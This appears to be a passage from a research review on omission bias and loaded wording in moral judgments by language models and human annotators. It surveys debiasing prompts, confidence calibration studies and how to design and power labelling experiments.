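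Next, the researchers gave each pair to one language model with five different prompts, which told it to reason as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist or a contractualist (who asks which action nobody could reasonably reject). They kept only the 218 pairs for which at least one of these simulated philosophers consistently favoured the act and at least one consistently opposed it.

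They tested eight models and calculated three rates for each, classifying the answers as in the deer case. For n pairs, the rates are:

- omission bias rate = (pairs with "no" to both) / n
- action bias rate = (pairs with "yes" to both) / n
- consistent rate = (pairs with one "yes" and one "no") / n

The rates of omission bias, "yes" answers to both questions, and consistent answers add up to 100%, so when one falls, at least one of the others must rise. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias rate, 6%, but it answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs and was consistent in 71%. Llama 3.1 70B had a higher omission bias rate, 11%, but was consistent in 84% of pairs. Larger models had less omission bias than smaller ones from the same family. The rate was 49% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 11% for the 70-billion one.

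OMIT uses only the questions in the first and third rows of the deer table, where omission bias and a habit of answering "no" produce the same answers. Its omission bias rate may therefore include both. No people answered the 218 pairs, so the benchmark can't show whether the models are more biased than people.

### Four prompts

In the basic test, the models could answer only "yes" or "no". Lee and colleagues then tried four prompts that allowed longer answers.

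- *Reason first* told the model to think step by step before answering.
- *Argue against the answer*, based on Lord and colleagues' consider-the-opposite experiments, asked for a tentative answer, one sentence making the strongest case for the opposite, and a final answer.
- *Imagine the reverse* asked for a tentative answer and a reason. The model then had to imagine that whatever would happen by default now needed a decision, judge that version afresh, and return to the original question.
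- *Principle first* asked for a general moral position in one sentence, without the words "yes" or "no" or the verb in the question. The model then applied it.

The table shows averages over the eight models, in percent. The last column is "no" to both minus "yes" to both.

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent | Net omission bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 | 23.8 |
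| Reason first | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 | −0.3 |
| Argue against the answer | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 | 35.1 |
| Imagine the reverse | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 | 55.4 |
| Principle first | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 | 9.6 |

The prompt to argue against the answer increased omission bias in six of the eight models, from 27% to 65% in Qwen3.5 9B. The prompt to imagine the reverse increased it in all eight and had the worst results of the four prompts. It was also the closest of the four to running a paired-frame test in one's head, which looked like a promising instruction for human annotators.

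Reasoning first reduced omission bias in all eight models, but on average action bias rose by about half as much as omission bias fell. An experimenter who gave each version to a separate group would see only the net figure in the last column. Reasoning brought that figure almost exactly to zero, so the experimenter might report that the prompt had removed the bias, even though the models still contradicted themselves on 28% of the pairs, compared with 36% before.

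Stating a principle first made the larger Llama less consistent, because its omission bias fell from 11% to 1% but its action bias rose from 5% to 19%. With the same instruction, the smaller Llama's omission bias rose from 49% to 90%.

Reasoning also made some consistent answers inconsistent. Lee and colleagues followed 517 cases in which a model had at first answered "no" to both questions. After reasoning, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed as they were, and 73 changed to "yes" to both. On their own, those 270 would have raised the share of consistent pairs by about 16 points, but it rose by only 8. Roughly 130 pairs that had been consistent must therefore have become inconsistent. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

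*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports a similar move towards "yes". The researchers asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, a model built to reason before it answers, for advice on two trolley dilemmas, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never advised pushing the man. o1-mini advised pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time. The two models differ in more than reasoning, and each dilemma had only one wording, so the comparison can't show whether o1-mini is more consistent or just more likely to say "yes".

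### Why arguing against the answer made things worse

Lee and colleagues think the order of the steps matters. In a hard case, a model may lean towards inaction before it has considered anything. If the prompt asks for an answer straight away, the reasoning that follows may only justify that answer. A model that starts from a principle can apply it to both questions. For example, if it first writes that nobody should prolong an animal's suffering, it should answer "yes" to having the friend kill the deer and "no" to stopping him.

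The results fit this explanation, since the two harmful prompts both ask for an answer first and the two helpful ones don't. But the prompts differ in other ways. The reasoning-first prompt lets a model write at any length, while the prompt to argue against the answer allows one sentence. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers would need a prompt that asks for an answer and then for reasoning of any length, or one that asks for arguments on both sides before any answer.

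The explanation is also incomplete, because the basic test requires an immediate answer too, yet it produced less omission bias than the two harmful prompts. If a model only justifies its first answer, the extra steps should make no difference. For the omission bias rate to go up, either the request for a tentative answer must produce more "no" answers, or the later steps must change some "yes" answers to "no". Perhaps a strong one-sentence case against acting ("you might be wrong, and it can't be undone") is easier to write than one against doing nothing. Comparing the tentative answers with the final ones would show which of these happened.

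The researchers also checked how often models that reasoned first mentioned moral principles without being asked. Principles or duties came up in 61% of the cases that became consistent, 62% of those that moved to "yes" to both, and 45% of those that stayed at "no" to both. Models therefore mentioned principles more often when they changed their answers, whether or not the change removed the contradiction. Lee and colleagues say that such reasoning isn't enough. Some principles, such as the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it, can lead to "no" on both questions.

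### What other studies counted as correct

Some prompts have done much better than these, but mostly on tasks with a different kind of right answer.

In *Could you be wrong*, the psychologist Thomas Hills asked ChatGPT that question after it had answered a prompt. In one example, ChatGPT had sorted words between two names, giving Sara "home" and "family" and John "salary" and "office". When asked if it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes and offered to redo the list. Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results. When he used a dilemma from research on omission bias, ChatGPT first brought up more familiar moral biases and mentioned omission bias only after he repeated the question.

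Hills did not count how many final answers improved in these demonstrations, and he gave no examples in which the first answer had been sound. A model that replied "yes, I could be wrong" to everything would look just as thoughtful. A labelling project would have to check whether the verdicts change, and whether they change only where the wording had affected them.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four kinds of bias and measured how much a debiasing instruction helped.

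| Kind of bias | Example | What counted as unbiased | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | An irrelevant high number raises an estimate | The same answer as without the number | 4.4% worse |
| Information processing | The order of two products changes the preference | Agreement with a reference ranking | 1.1% worse |
| Social | A stereotype fills a gap in an ambiguous story | "Cannot be determined" | 5.9% better |
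| Response | The model picks the first option in an opinion question | Picking the first option half the time | 40.5% better |

The last score is a little odd, because a model choosing at random would have picked the first option about 37% of the time and scored 0.74 out of 1, while one that picked it half the time would have scored 1. Still, the models had been picking the first option about 78% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The improvement matters for projects that ask a model which of two answers is morally better, because the model may choose an answer just because it comes first.

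The judgment group, which includes anchoring and a preference for the status quo, is the closest to omission bias, and the instruction made the models less accurate on it. None of the tasks was a moral dilemma.

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, taught models five methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. One is to replace a stereotype with a fairer assumption, and another is to imagine someone who defies it. A third is to recall a pleasant meeting with a member of the group, which a model has to invent. The researchers put worked examples in the prompt, trained the models on such examples, or had the models revise their first answers. Revision worked best, alone or after training, and training alone helped only modestly. The five methods gave similar results, so revising the answer probably mattered more than which psychological method the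 model used.

This seems to contradict OMIT, where asking a model to reconsider its first answer made things worse. But Raj and colleagues measured how far a model was from the score an unbiased model would get. On two of their five benchmarks, that score means choosing the stereotyped sentence half the time, which a model choosing at random would also do. Their revision step also told the model to look for a stereotype and which way to correct it, while an instruction to argue against a moral verdict doesn't specify what error to look for or which way to correct.

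*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) comes closest to the problem of loaded wording. It compared questions that put the same stereotype in opposite ways, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". On a benchmark of ambiguous stories about social groups, eight models were on average about twice as biased when the question was worded negatively. Earlier debiasing prompts often produced a general shift, reducing the average bias without closing the gap between wordings. The researchers then had each model consider the other wording, write itself guidelines for fairness, and revise its answer, which reduced the gap by 92%.

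That looks like a success for the approach that failed worst in OMIT, but the tests differ. Lim and colleagues supplied the other wording, while the OMIT prompt left the model to imagine it. Also, the right answer to every ambiguous story is "Unknown", so a model that always chose "Unknown" would show no bias and no gap between wordings. OMIT allows only "yes" or "no", so a cautious model can only express its caution by favoring inaction.

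A moral label is usually more like OMIT's answers, because "we can't tell" is not a verdict on whether an act is wrong. If a project lets its model decline to judge, a debiasing prompt may reduce the bias by removing disputed cases from the dataset. A project that tests such a prompt should also count how often the model declines.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* objects more broadly that whoever removes a cognitive bias has to decide how a model should answer instead, and it suggests keeping biases that work well in practice. One could check whether a bias works well for weather forecasts, but no later result would show which verdict on the deer had worked better.

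### What this says about human raters

A result for one model applies directly only to that model. Stating a principle, for example, helped most of the eight models but made one much worse. A project that labels with a language model can run OMIT's test on its own cases with its own prompt, and should repeat the test whenever it changes models.

The results are poor evidence about people. Cheung and colleagues found that chatbots tended to answer "no" in a way that people did not. If correcting that tendency is part of what reasoning does at first, that part of its effect wouldn't carry over to human annotators. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", a difference that would affect few people's answers. They concluded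 that earlier claims about the moral judgments of models could not be upheld.

Models also follow instructions differently from human annotators. A model told to write one sentence for the opposite side will generally do so for every case, while an annotator paid by the item may skip it. A model that gets each case in a new conversation doesn't remember the previous one or get tired, so its labels can't be used to measure order effects in a queue.

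Centaur learned to imitate participants in past psychology experiments, and nobody seems to have run the experiment that labelling projects need. This may limit its value as a substitute, although its training and its lack of the chatbots' biases make it appealing.

Models are more useful for preparing the human experiment. Researchers could run fifty draft passages through several models in an afternoon and read the models' written reasons to find instructions that encourage labelers to invent facts, and to find pairs of cases that differ in more ways than intended.

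## Telling changed labels from changed confidence

A debiasing passage may change annotators' confidence without changing their labels, so experiments that test such passages have to record both. Most of the evidence on how instructions affect confidence comes from trivia questions.

### Reasons and overconfidence

Researchers usually measure confidence by asking people questions with two possible answers. People choose one and state the probability that they are right, from 50% to 100%. Someone is well calibrated if she is right about 80% of the time when she says 80%. Most people are overconfident, meaning their average stated probability is higher than the share of questions they get right. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff and colleagues, people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain.

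Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people settle on an answer and then think mostly of evidence for it. They analysed data from 68 volunteers. The volunteers first gave ordinary answers to ten questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten more questions, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer before choosing, spending about three minutes on each question.

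Writing the reasons lowered average confidence from 72.0% to 69.7%, and the share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. Overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. Of that 6.3-point improvement, 4.0 points came from more correct answers and 2.3 from lower confidence. The fall in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in correct answers could have been chance.

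The second experiment used shorter instructions, closer to what a guideline could include. Two hundred volunteers answered 30 questions normally. On another 30, they chose an answer and then wrote the best reason supporting it, the best reason against it, or one of each.

| Reason requested | Confidence without it | Confidence with it | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
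| Supporting | 72.2% | 71.6% | 62.4% | 62.2% |
| Against | 71.3% | 70.4% | 63.8% | 65.3% |
| One of each | 71.2% | 70.3% | 64.5% | 64.6% |

None of the changes in the table was significant. The only reliable improvement was that people who wrote a reason against their answer became better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities moved closer to the share of answers they got right at each probability level. That is a much smaller result than "one contrary reason makes people less sure". The task was also hard, and the researchers left out 11 of the 66 people in this group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons, though the result held when those people were included.

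Calibration did not improve in the group that wrote one supporting and one contrary reason. This matters for guideline writers, who might naturally ask annotators to "weigh the arguments for and against." Koriat and colleagues noticed that people in this group often wrote a contrary reason that merely qualified the supporting one. They tested another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and calibration did not improve for them either.

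In the first experiment, volunteers also rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence rose with the strength of their main reason for the chosen answer (correlation 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of their main reason against it (−0.02). The researchers suggest that having to write contrary reasons makes people less sure in general, while they still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. An annotator might therefore write a strong objection to her verdict on mercy killing and a weak one to her verdict on shoplifting, and lower her confidence in both by the same amount.

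### Answers in one study, confidence in the next

Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) report in *Option fixation* that researchers have had trouble repeating the 1980 result. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) tested a similar instruction twice in *Known Unknowns*. In the first test, students answered four-option questions, and some had to write two reasons supporting an option they had rejected. In the second, people answered ten two-option questions normally, then ten with the instruction.

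Other participants considered the unknowns instead, writing down two pieces of missing information that would help them choose. For a question about which car has the largest engine, one example was "I don't know if a Lancer is a sedan or an SUV".

| Test and instruction | Confidence without it | Confidence with it | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, consider the alternative | 61.1% | 61.4% | 37.6% | 44.2% |
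| Four options, consider the unknowns | 61.1% | 56.8% | 37.6% | 41.3% |
| Two options, consider the alternative | 68.0% | 66.0% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Two options, consider the unknowns | 67.8% | 62.8% | 62.3% | 62.0% |

In one test, considering the alternative improved people's answers but not their confidence, while in the other it lowered their confidence but did not change their answers. Anyone who had recorded only one measure would have called the same instruction a success in one test and a failure in the other. Walters and colleagues overstate how much the 1980 instruction improved answers. They report that 69.7% of answers were correct when people gave reasons, but that figure was the average confidence.

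Considering the unknowns had a more predictable effect. It lowered confidence both times and did not significantly change the answers. On topics where people tended to be overconfident, it cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. It made little difference on the other topics, though the difference in effect between the two kinds of topic narrowly missed significance.

An annotator labelling a moral case could note that she doesn't know how much a landlord raised the rent or whether his tenants could afford it. The evidence suggests she would become less sure that he acted wrongly but would still mark him "wrong". The instruction also fits poorly with the usual rule to judge a case as written and assume ordinary circumstances, because it leads her to treat everything the text leaves out as missing information.

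Sieck and colleagues think answers and confidence can diverge because people pick whichever option seems more familiar, then build an explanation for it and base their confidence on how good the explanation seems. To interrupt this, they had people choose an answer and then judge each option separately, as if it were the only one they had seen. Confidence and overconfidence fell in both experiments. Because people had already chosen, the procedure could change only how sure they were.

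Lowering people's confidence can make it less accurate. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, gave 150 students questions of varying difficulty. The students were overconfident on hard questions, where they were right 21% of the time and 28.5% confident, and underconfident on easy ones, where they were right 79% of the time and 67.6% confident. An instruction that lowered everyone's confidence by ten points would have roughly corrected the overconfidence on hard questions but made the students even more underconfident on easy ones.

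Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether an annotator who is 90% sure that an act is wrong is overconfident. Psychologists who study training distinguish a person's level of confidence from her ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, a preprint by Zhai, Yang and colleagues that combines 46 articles, reports effects of 0.49 standard deviations on the level and 0.33 on the ability. In disputed moral cases, only the level can be measured, and a drop in it could reflect greater humility or lost information.

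### Two wordings and two guidelines

The simplest experiment that can separate these effects crosses two versions of each case with two guidelines. In version A the landlord "squeezed" his tenants for more rent, and in version B he "raised" the rent. Half the annotators, chosen at random, get a guideline with the debiasing passage. The other half get the same guideline with an equally long passage on an unrelated topic, such as when to take breaks, because a longer guideline may itself make people more careful or more tired. Each annotator sees only one version of each case, with A and B versions mixed, and gets the cases in her own random order.

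After each verdict, the annotator states the probability that the act is wrong, from 0% to 100%. Asking everyone this question is better than asking how sure they are and comparing only those who chose "wrong" under each guideline. If the passage moves the least certain of them to "acceptable", those who still say "wrong" will look more confident on average, although none of them has become more confident. The instructions should also explain that the number expresses how likely the act is to be wrong, not how seriously wrong it is. An annotator who is certain that a white lie is slightly wrong should answer 100%.

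Let A₀ and B₀ be the shares of labels that say "wrong" for the two versions without the passage, and A₁ and B₁ the shares with it. Then

bias without the passage = A₀ − B₀

bias with the passage = A₁ − B₁

bias reduction = (A₀ − B₀) − (A₁ − B₁)

general shift = (A₁ + B₁)/2 − (A₀ + B₀)/2.

The same sums done on the stated probabilities give the effect on the soft labels.

### An example with 1,600 labels

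The figures below are invented. Each of the four combinations, or cells, has 400 labels, and for now each label comes from a different person.

| | "Squeezed" | "Raised" | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 60% |
| With the passage | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 66.5% |

The general shift is 6.5 points and the bias reduction is 3 points. To judge whether either could be luck, a researcher needs its margin of error. A share p based on n labels has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The bias reduction adds and subtracts all four shares, so its variance is the sum of their variances:

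(0.2100 + 0.2500 + 0.1875 + 0.2436)/400 = 0.0022.

The square root of that is 0.047, and multiplying it by 1.96, the usual figure for 95% confidence, gives a margin of about 9.3 points. The general shift is the difference between two averages, each half the sum of two shares, so its margin is half as large, about 4.6 points.

The 6.5-point shift is therefore larger than chance would easily produce. With the passage, annotators called more acts wrong, as the philosophers did with some trolley cases when they reflected. The data are compatible with anything from a 6-point rise in the bias to a 12-point fall, so they do not show whether the passage reduced it.

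A common mistake is to test the gap separately under each guideline. Suppose the gap were 8 points without the passage and 5 with it, with all the shares close to 50%. The margin of error on each gap would be about 7 points, so the 8-point gap would be statistically significant and the 5-point gap would not. That difference in significance would not show that the passage had removed the bias, because the gap would have fallen by only 3 points, with a margin of error of almost 10.

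How many labels would be enough? A study has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. For a bias reduction of d, the number of labels needed in each cell is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.89/d²,

where 0.89 is the sum of the four p(1 − p) terms above. Halving the 20-point gap means a fall of 10 points, so d = 0.10 and n is about 700. For a fall of 3 points, n is nearly 8,000.

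Showing that the bias exists takes far fewer labels, since about 90 per version would detect a 20-point gap. Detecting a halving of that gap takes eight times as many per cell, because an effect half the size needs four times the data and comparing four uncertain shares has twice the variance of comparing two. With 400 labels per cell, the chance of detecting a halving is only about 56%. A pilot study that easily finds the bias can therefore be much too small to show whether a passage reduces it.

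At 30 seconds a label, 700 labels per cell takes about 23 hours of paid work, which many projects could afford. Nearly 8,000 per cell takes about 260 hours. A researcher who could afford only the smaller study might miss a small benefit, but a small benefit may not justify a longer guideline anyway.

Large shifts can also shrink the gap between two wordings, because percentages get closer together as they approach 100%. Without the passage, 70% of verdicts are "wrong" for "squeezed" and 50% for "raised", which gives odds of 2.33 and 1. If a passage made annotators severe enough to multiply both odds by 4.5, the shares would become 91% and 82%. The gap would fall from 20 points to under 10, although the wording would still multiply the odds by 2.33. Researchers should report the odds ratio as well as the gap, and choose cases on which verdicts are not already nearly unanimous.

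### Several labels from one annotator

In real projects, one person labels many cases. If she is harsher than average, all her labels lean the same way, so her twentieth label adds less new information than a first label from somebody else. A standard formula for the loss is

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of labels per annotator and r is the correlation between two labels from the same person. With 20 labels each and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 2.9. If each annotator works in only one cell, 400 labels are then worth about 138 independent ones, and the 700 needed to detect a halving of the bias become about 2,000.

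Giving each annotator a mixture of versions avoids part of this loss. An annotator's harshness raises her scores for "squeezed" and "raised" alike, so it cancels out of the gap between them. It still affects the general shift, because she works under only one guideline. In the example, the margin of error on the shift would grow from 4.6 points to about 7.9, so the 6.5-point shift would no longer be clearly different from zero.

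People also differ in how much the wording sways them. A group of 40 annotators may by chance include more of the easily swayed ones, and collecting more labels from the same 40 won't correct that, so the researcher has to recruit more people. She also needs many cases, because "squeezed" may have a strong effect in a story about rent and other loaded verbs may have none elsewhere. She can't learn much about the rest of the queue from 400 labels on five cases. Her statistical model should allow for differences between annotators and between cases, or the margins of error will be too narrow.

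### How confidence reaches a model

Five annotators judge a case and state the probability that the act is wrong. They then judge it again under a guideline that makes them all less sure.

| | Probabilities of "wrong" | Votes | Share of votes | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| After | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

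None of the labelers changed their label, so the hard label is still "wrong" and a soft label based on the share of votes is still 0.80. Only a soft label that averages the labelers' probabilities changes, from 0.74 to 0.68.

A model that learns from soft labels typically receives a penalty of −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)], where q is the soft label and p is the model's own probability of "wrong". The penalty is smallest when p equals q, so training now pulls the model towards 0.68. If a developer later sets the model to object only when its probability of "wrong" is above 0.7, the model would have objected to this act before but won't now. A project that discards cases between 0.3 and 0.7 as too uncertain would drop this case.

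How much the soft label changes depends on how lopsided the vote is. When every annotator moves 0.1 towards 0.5, the soft label moves by 0.1 in a unanimous case, by 0.06 in the 4-to-1 case, and not at all in an evenly split case, where the two sides cancel. Lower confidence therefore changes the soft labels most on the cases that annotators agree about, which least need debiasing.

It can also look like a reduction in bias. In the landlord example without the passage, 70% of annotators say "wrong" after reading "squeezed" and 50% after reading "raised". The example assumes that all of them are equally sure of their own verdicts.

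| | Soft label at 80% confidence | Soft label at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Squeezed" | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Raised" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The gap in the soft labels has fallen by a third, but the wording sways exactly as many people as before. A researcher who analysed only the soft labels would conclude that the intervention had worked.

A researcher could tell whether an instruction reduced bias or only lowered confidence by checking differences that ought to be there. Suppose 95% of annotators call an act of torture wrong and 15% say so of a white lie. If every annotator is 80% confident, the average soft labels for the two acts differ by 0.48. If confidence falls to 70% and no one's judgment changes, they differ by 0.32, a third less. An instruction that shrinks this difference and the effect of a loaded verb in the same proportion has only compressed the scale. A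 useful instruction would shrink the effect of the verb and leave the difference between torture and a white lie unchanged.

### Annotators who give the expected answer

Asking annotators to consider how they might be wrong also hints that the project's organizers would prefer them not to answer 95%. An annotator can lower the number to 85% without thinking or committing to anything, and doing so makes her look careful. Confidence is therefore easier to adjust for show than a label, so a fall in confidence alone is weak evidence that annotators considered how they might be wrong.

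Crowd workers have reasons to give the answers they think project organizers want. The checklist in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* includes a question about whether workers have a financial or social incentive to judge some items differently from others. The dangers it lists include workers judging incorrectly because other people may examine their decisions, and workers putting in only the minimum effort.

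Pulford and Colman describe a 1987 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues in which people who expected to discuss their answers with their peers took longer to decide and were less overconfident. This suggests that they were concerned about how they would look, though the extra time may mean that they also thought harder. Arkes and colleagues also lowered confidence with feedback. Some people answered practice questions that were harder than they looked, and became underconfident when they learned how badly they had done. This kind of feedback needs questions with right answers, and even then it doesn't always work. Pulford and Colman told students the correct answer after every question and found no significant effect.

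The one-reason experiment from 1980 gives some evidence that people don't simply report the confidence an instruction calls for. If they did, those who had to write a reason supporting their answer should have become more confident, but their confidence went from 72.2% to 71.6%. However, people may not take a request for a supporting reason as a request to be more confident, whereas a request for a contrary reason fairly obviously invites doubt.

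Researchers can build stronger checks into the experiment:

- Include neutrally worded cases, which play the part of the sound arguments in the critical thinking study. If the passage changes their labels as much as those of the loaded cases, annotators are responding to its tone.
- Give another group a passage that describes the bias in the wrong direction, like the false warning about large numbers. If their labels follow it, they are correcting for what they read and not for anything they noticed in themselves.
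- Tell one more group outright what result the researcher hopes for. The difference between this group and the group with no passage is a rough estimate of how far a wish to please could move the labels. If the real passage has an effect of the same size, it may have no other.
- Ask everyone at the end what they think the study was about. People may work out the answer only when they hear the question, so this is the weakest of the checks.

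This matters less when annotators are applying a written policy. But if the project is meant to measure what people think is wrong, an annotator who marks an act "acceptable" because the guideline seemed to favor leniency has recorded a belief they don't hold.

### Asking again after three weeks

Annotators who adjusted their labels to suit the passage have little reason to keep doing so once it is out of sight, so it is useful to test the same people again weeks later. The researcher can mix the old cases with new ones and show the passage again to half of those who read it the first time. If the bias stays low in both halves, the annotators may have learned something, but if it stays low only in the half that sees the passage again, the project has to keep the passage on the screen.

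People change their minds for no particular reason, so the second round should repeat some of the old cases with the same wording and others with the opposite wording. Suppose, with invented figures, that annotators reverse their verdict on 15% of the cases whose wording is unchanged and on 25% of those where it has changed. Ordinary inconsistency would then explain most of the reversals, and only the extra 10 percentage points would be evidence that the wording mattered. The direction of the reversals matters too, since those caused by "squeezed" should mostly go from "acceptable" to "wrong".

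The cases that come back unchanged also allow a partial check on confidence, with the annotator's later answers standing in for the missing answer key. If she says she is 90% sure of her verdicts but repeats only 75% of them three weeks later, her opinions are less settled than she claims. Like the paired-frame test, this checks stability, not truth. In this limited sense, a passage that reduced her stated confidence to 75% would have made it more accurate, and one that reduced it to 60% would have lowered it too far.

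Three weeks may not be long enough for people to forget a striking case, and some will repeat the label they remember to stay consistent. Others won't return for the second round. In the Pittsburgh experiments with training games, about a fifth of participants missed the last test. A researcher who expects the same dropout rate and needs 700 labels per cell in the second round should collect about 875 in the first. She should also compare the first-round labels of people who returned with those of people who didn't, in case it was mainly the most careful annotators who returned.
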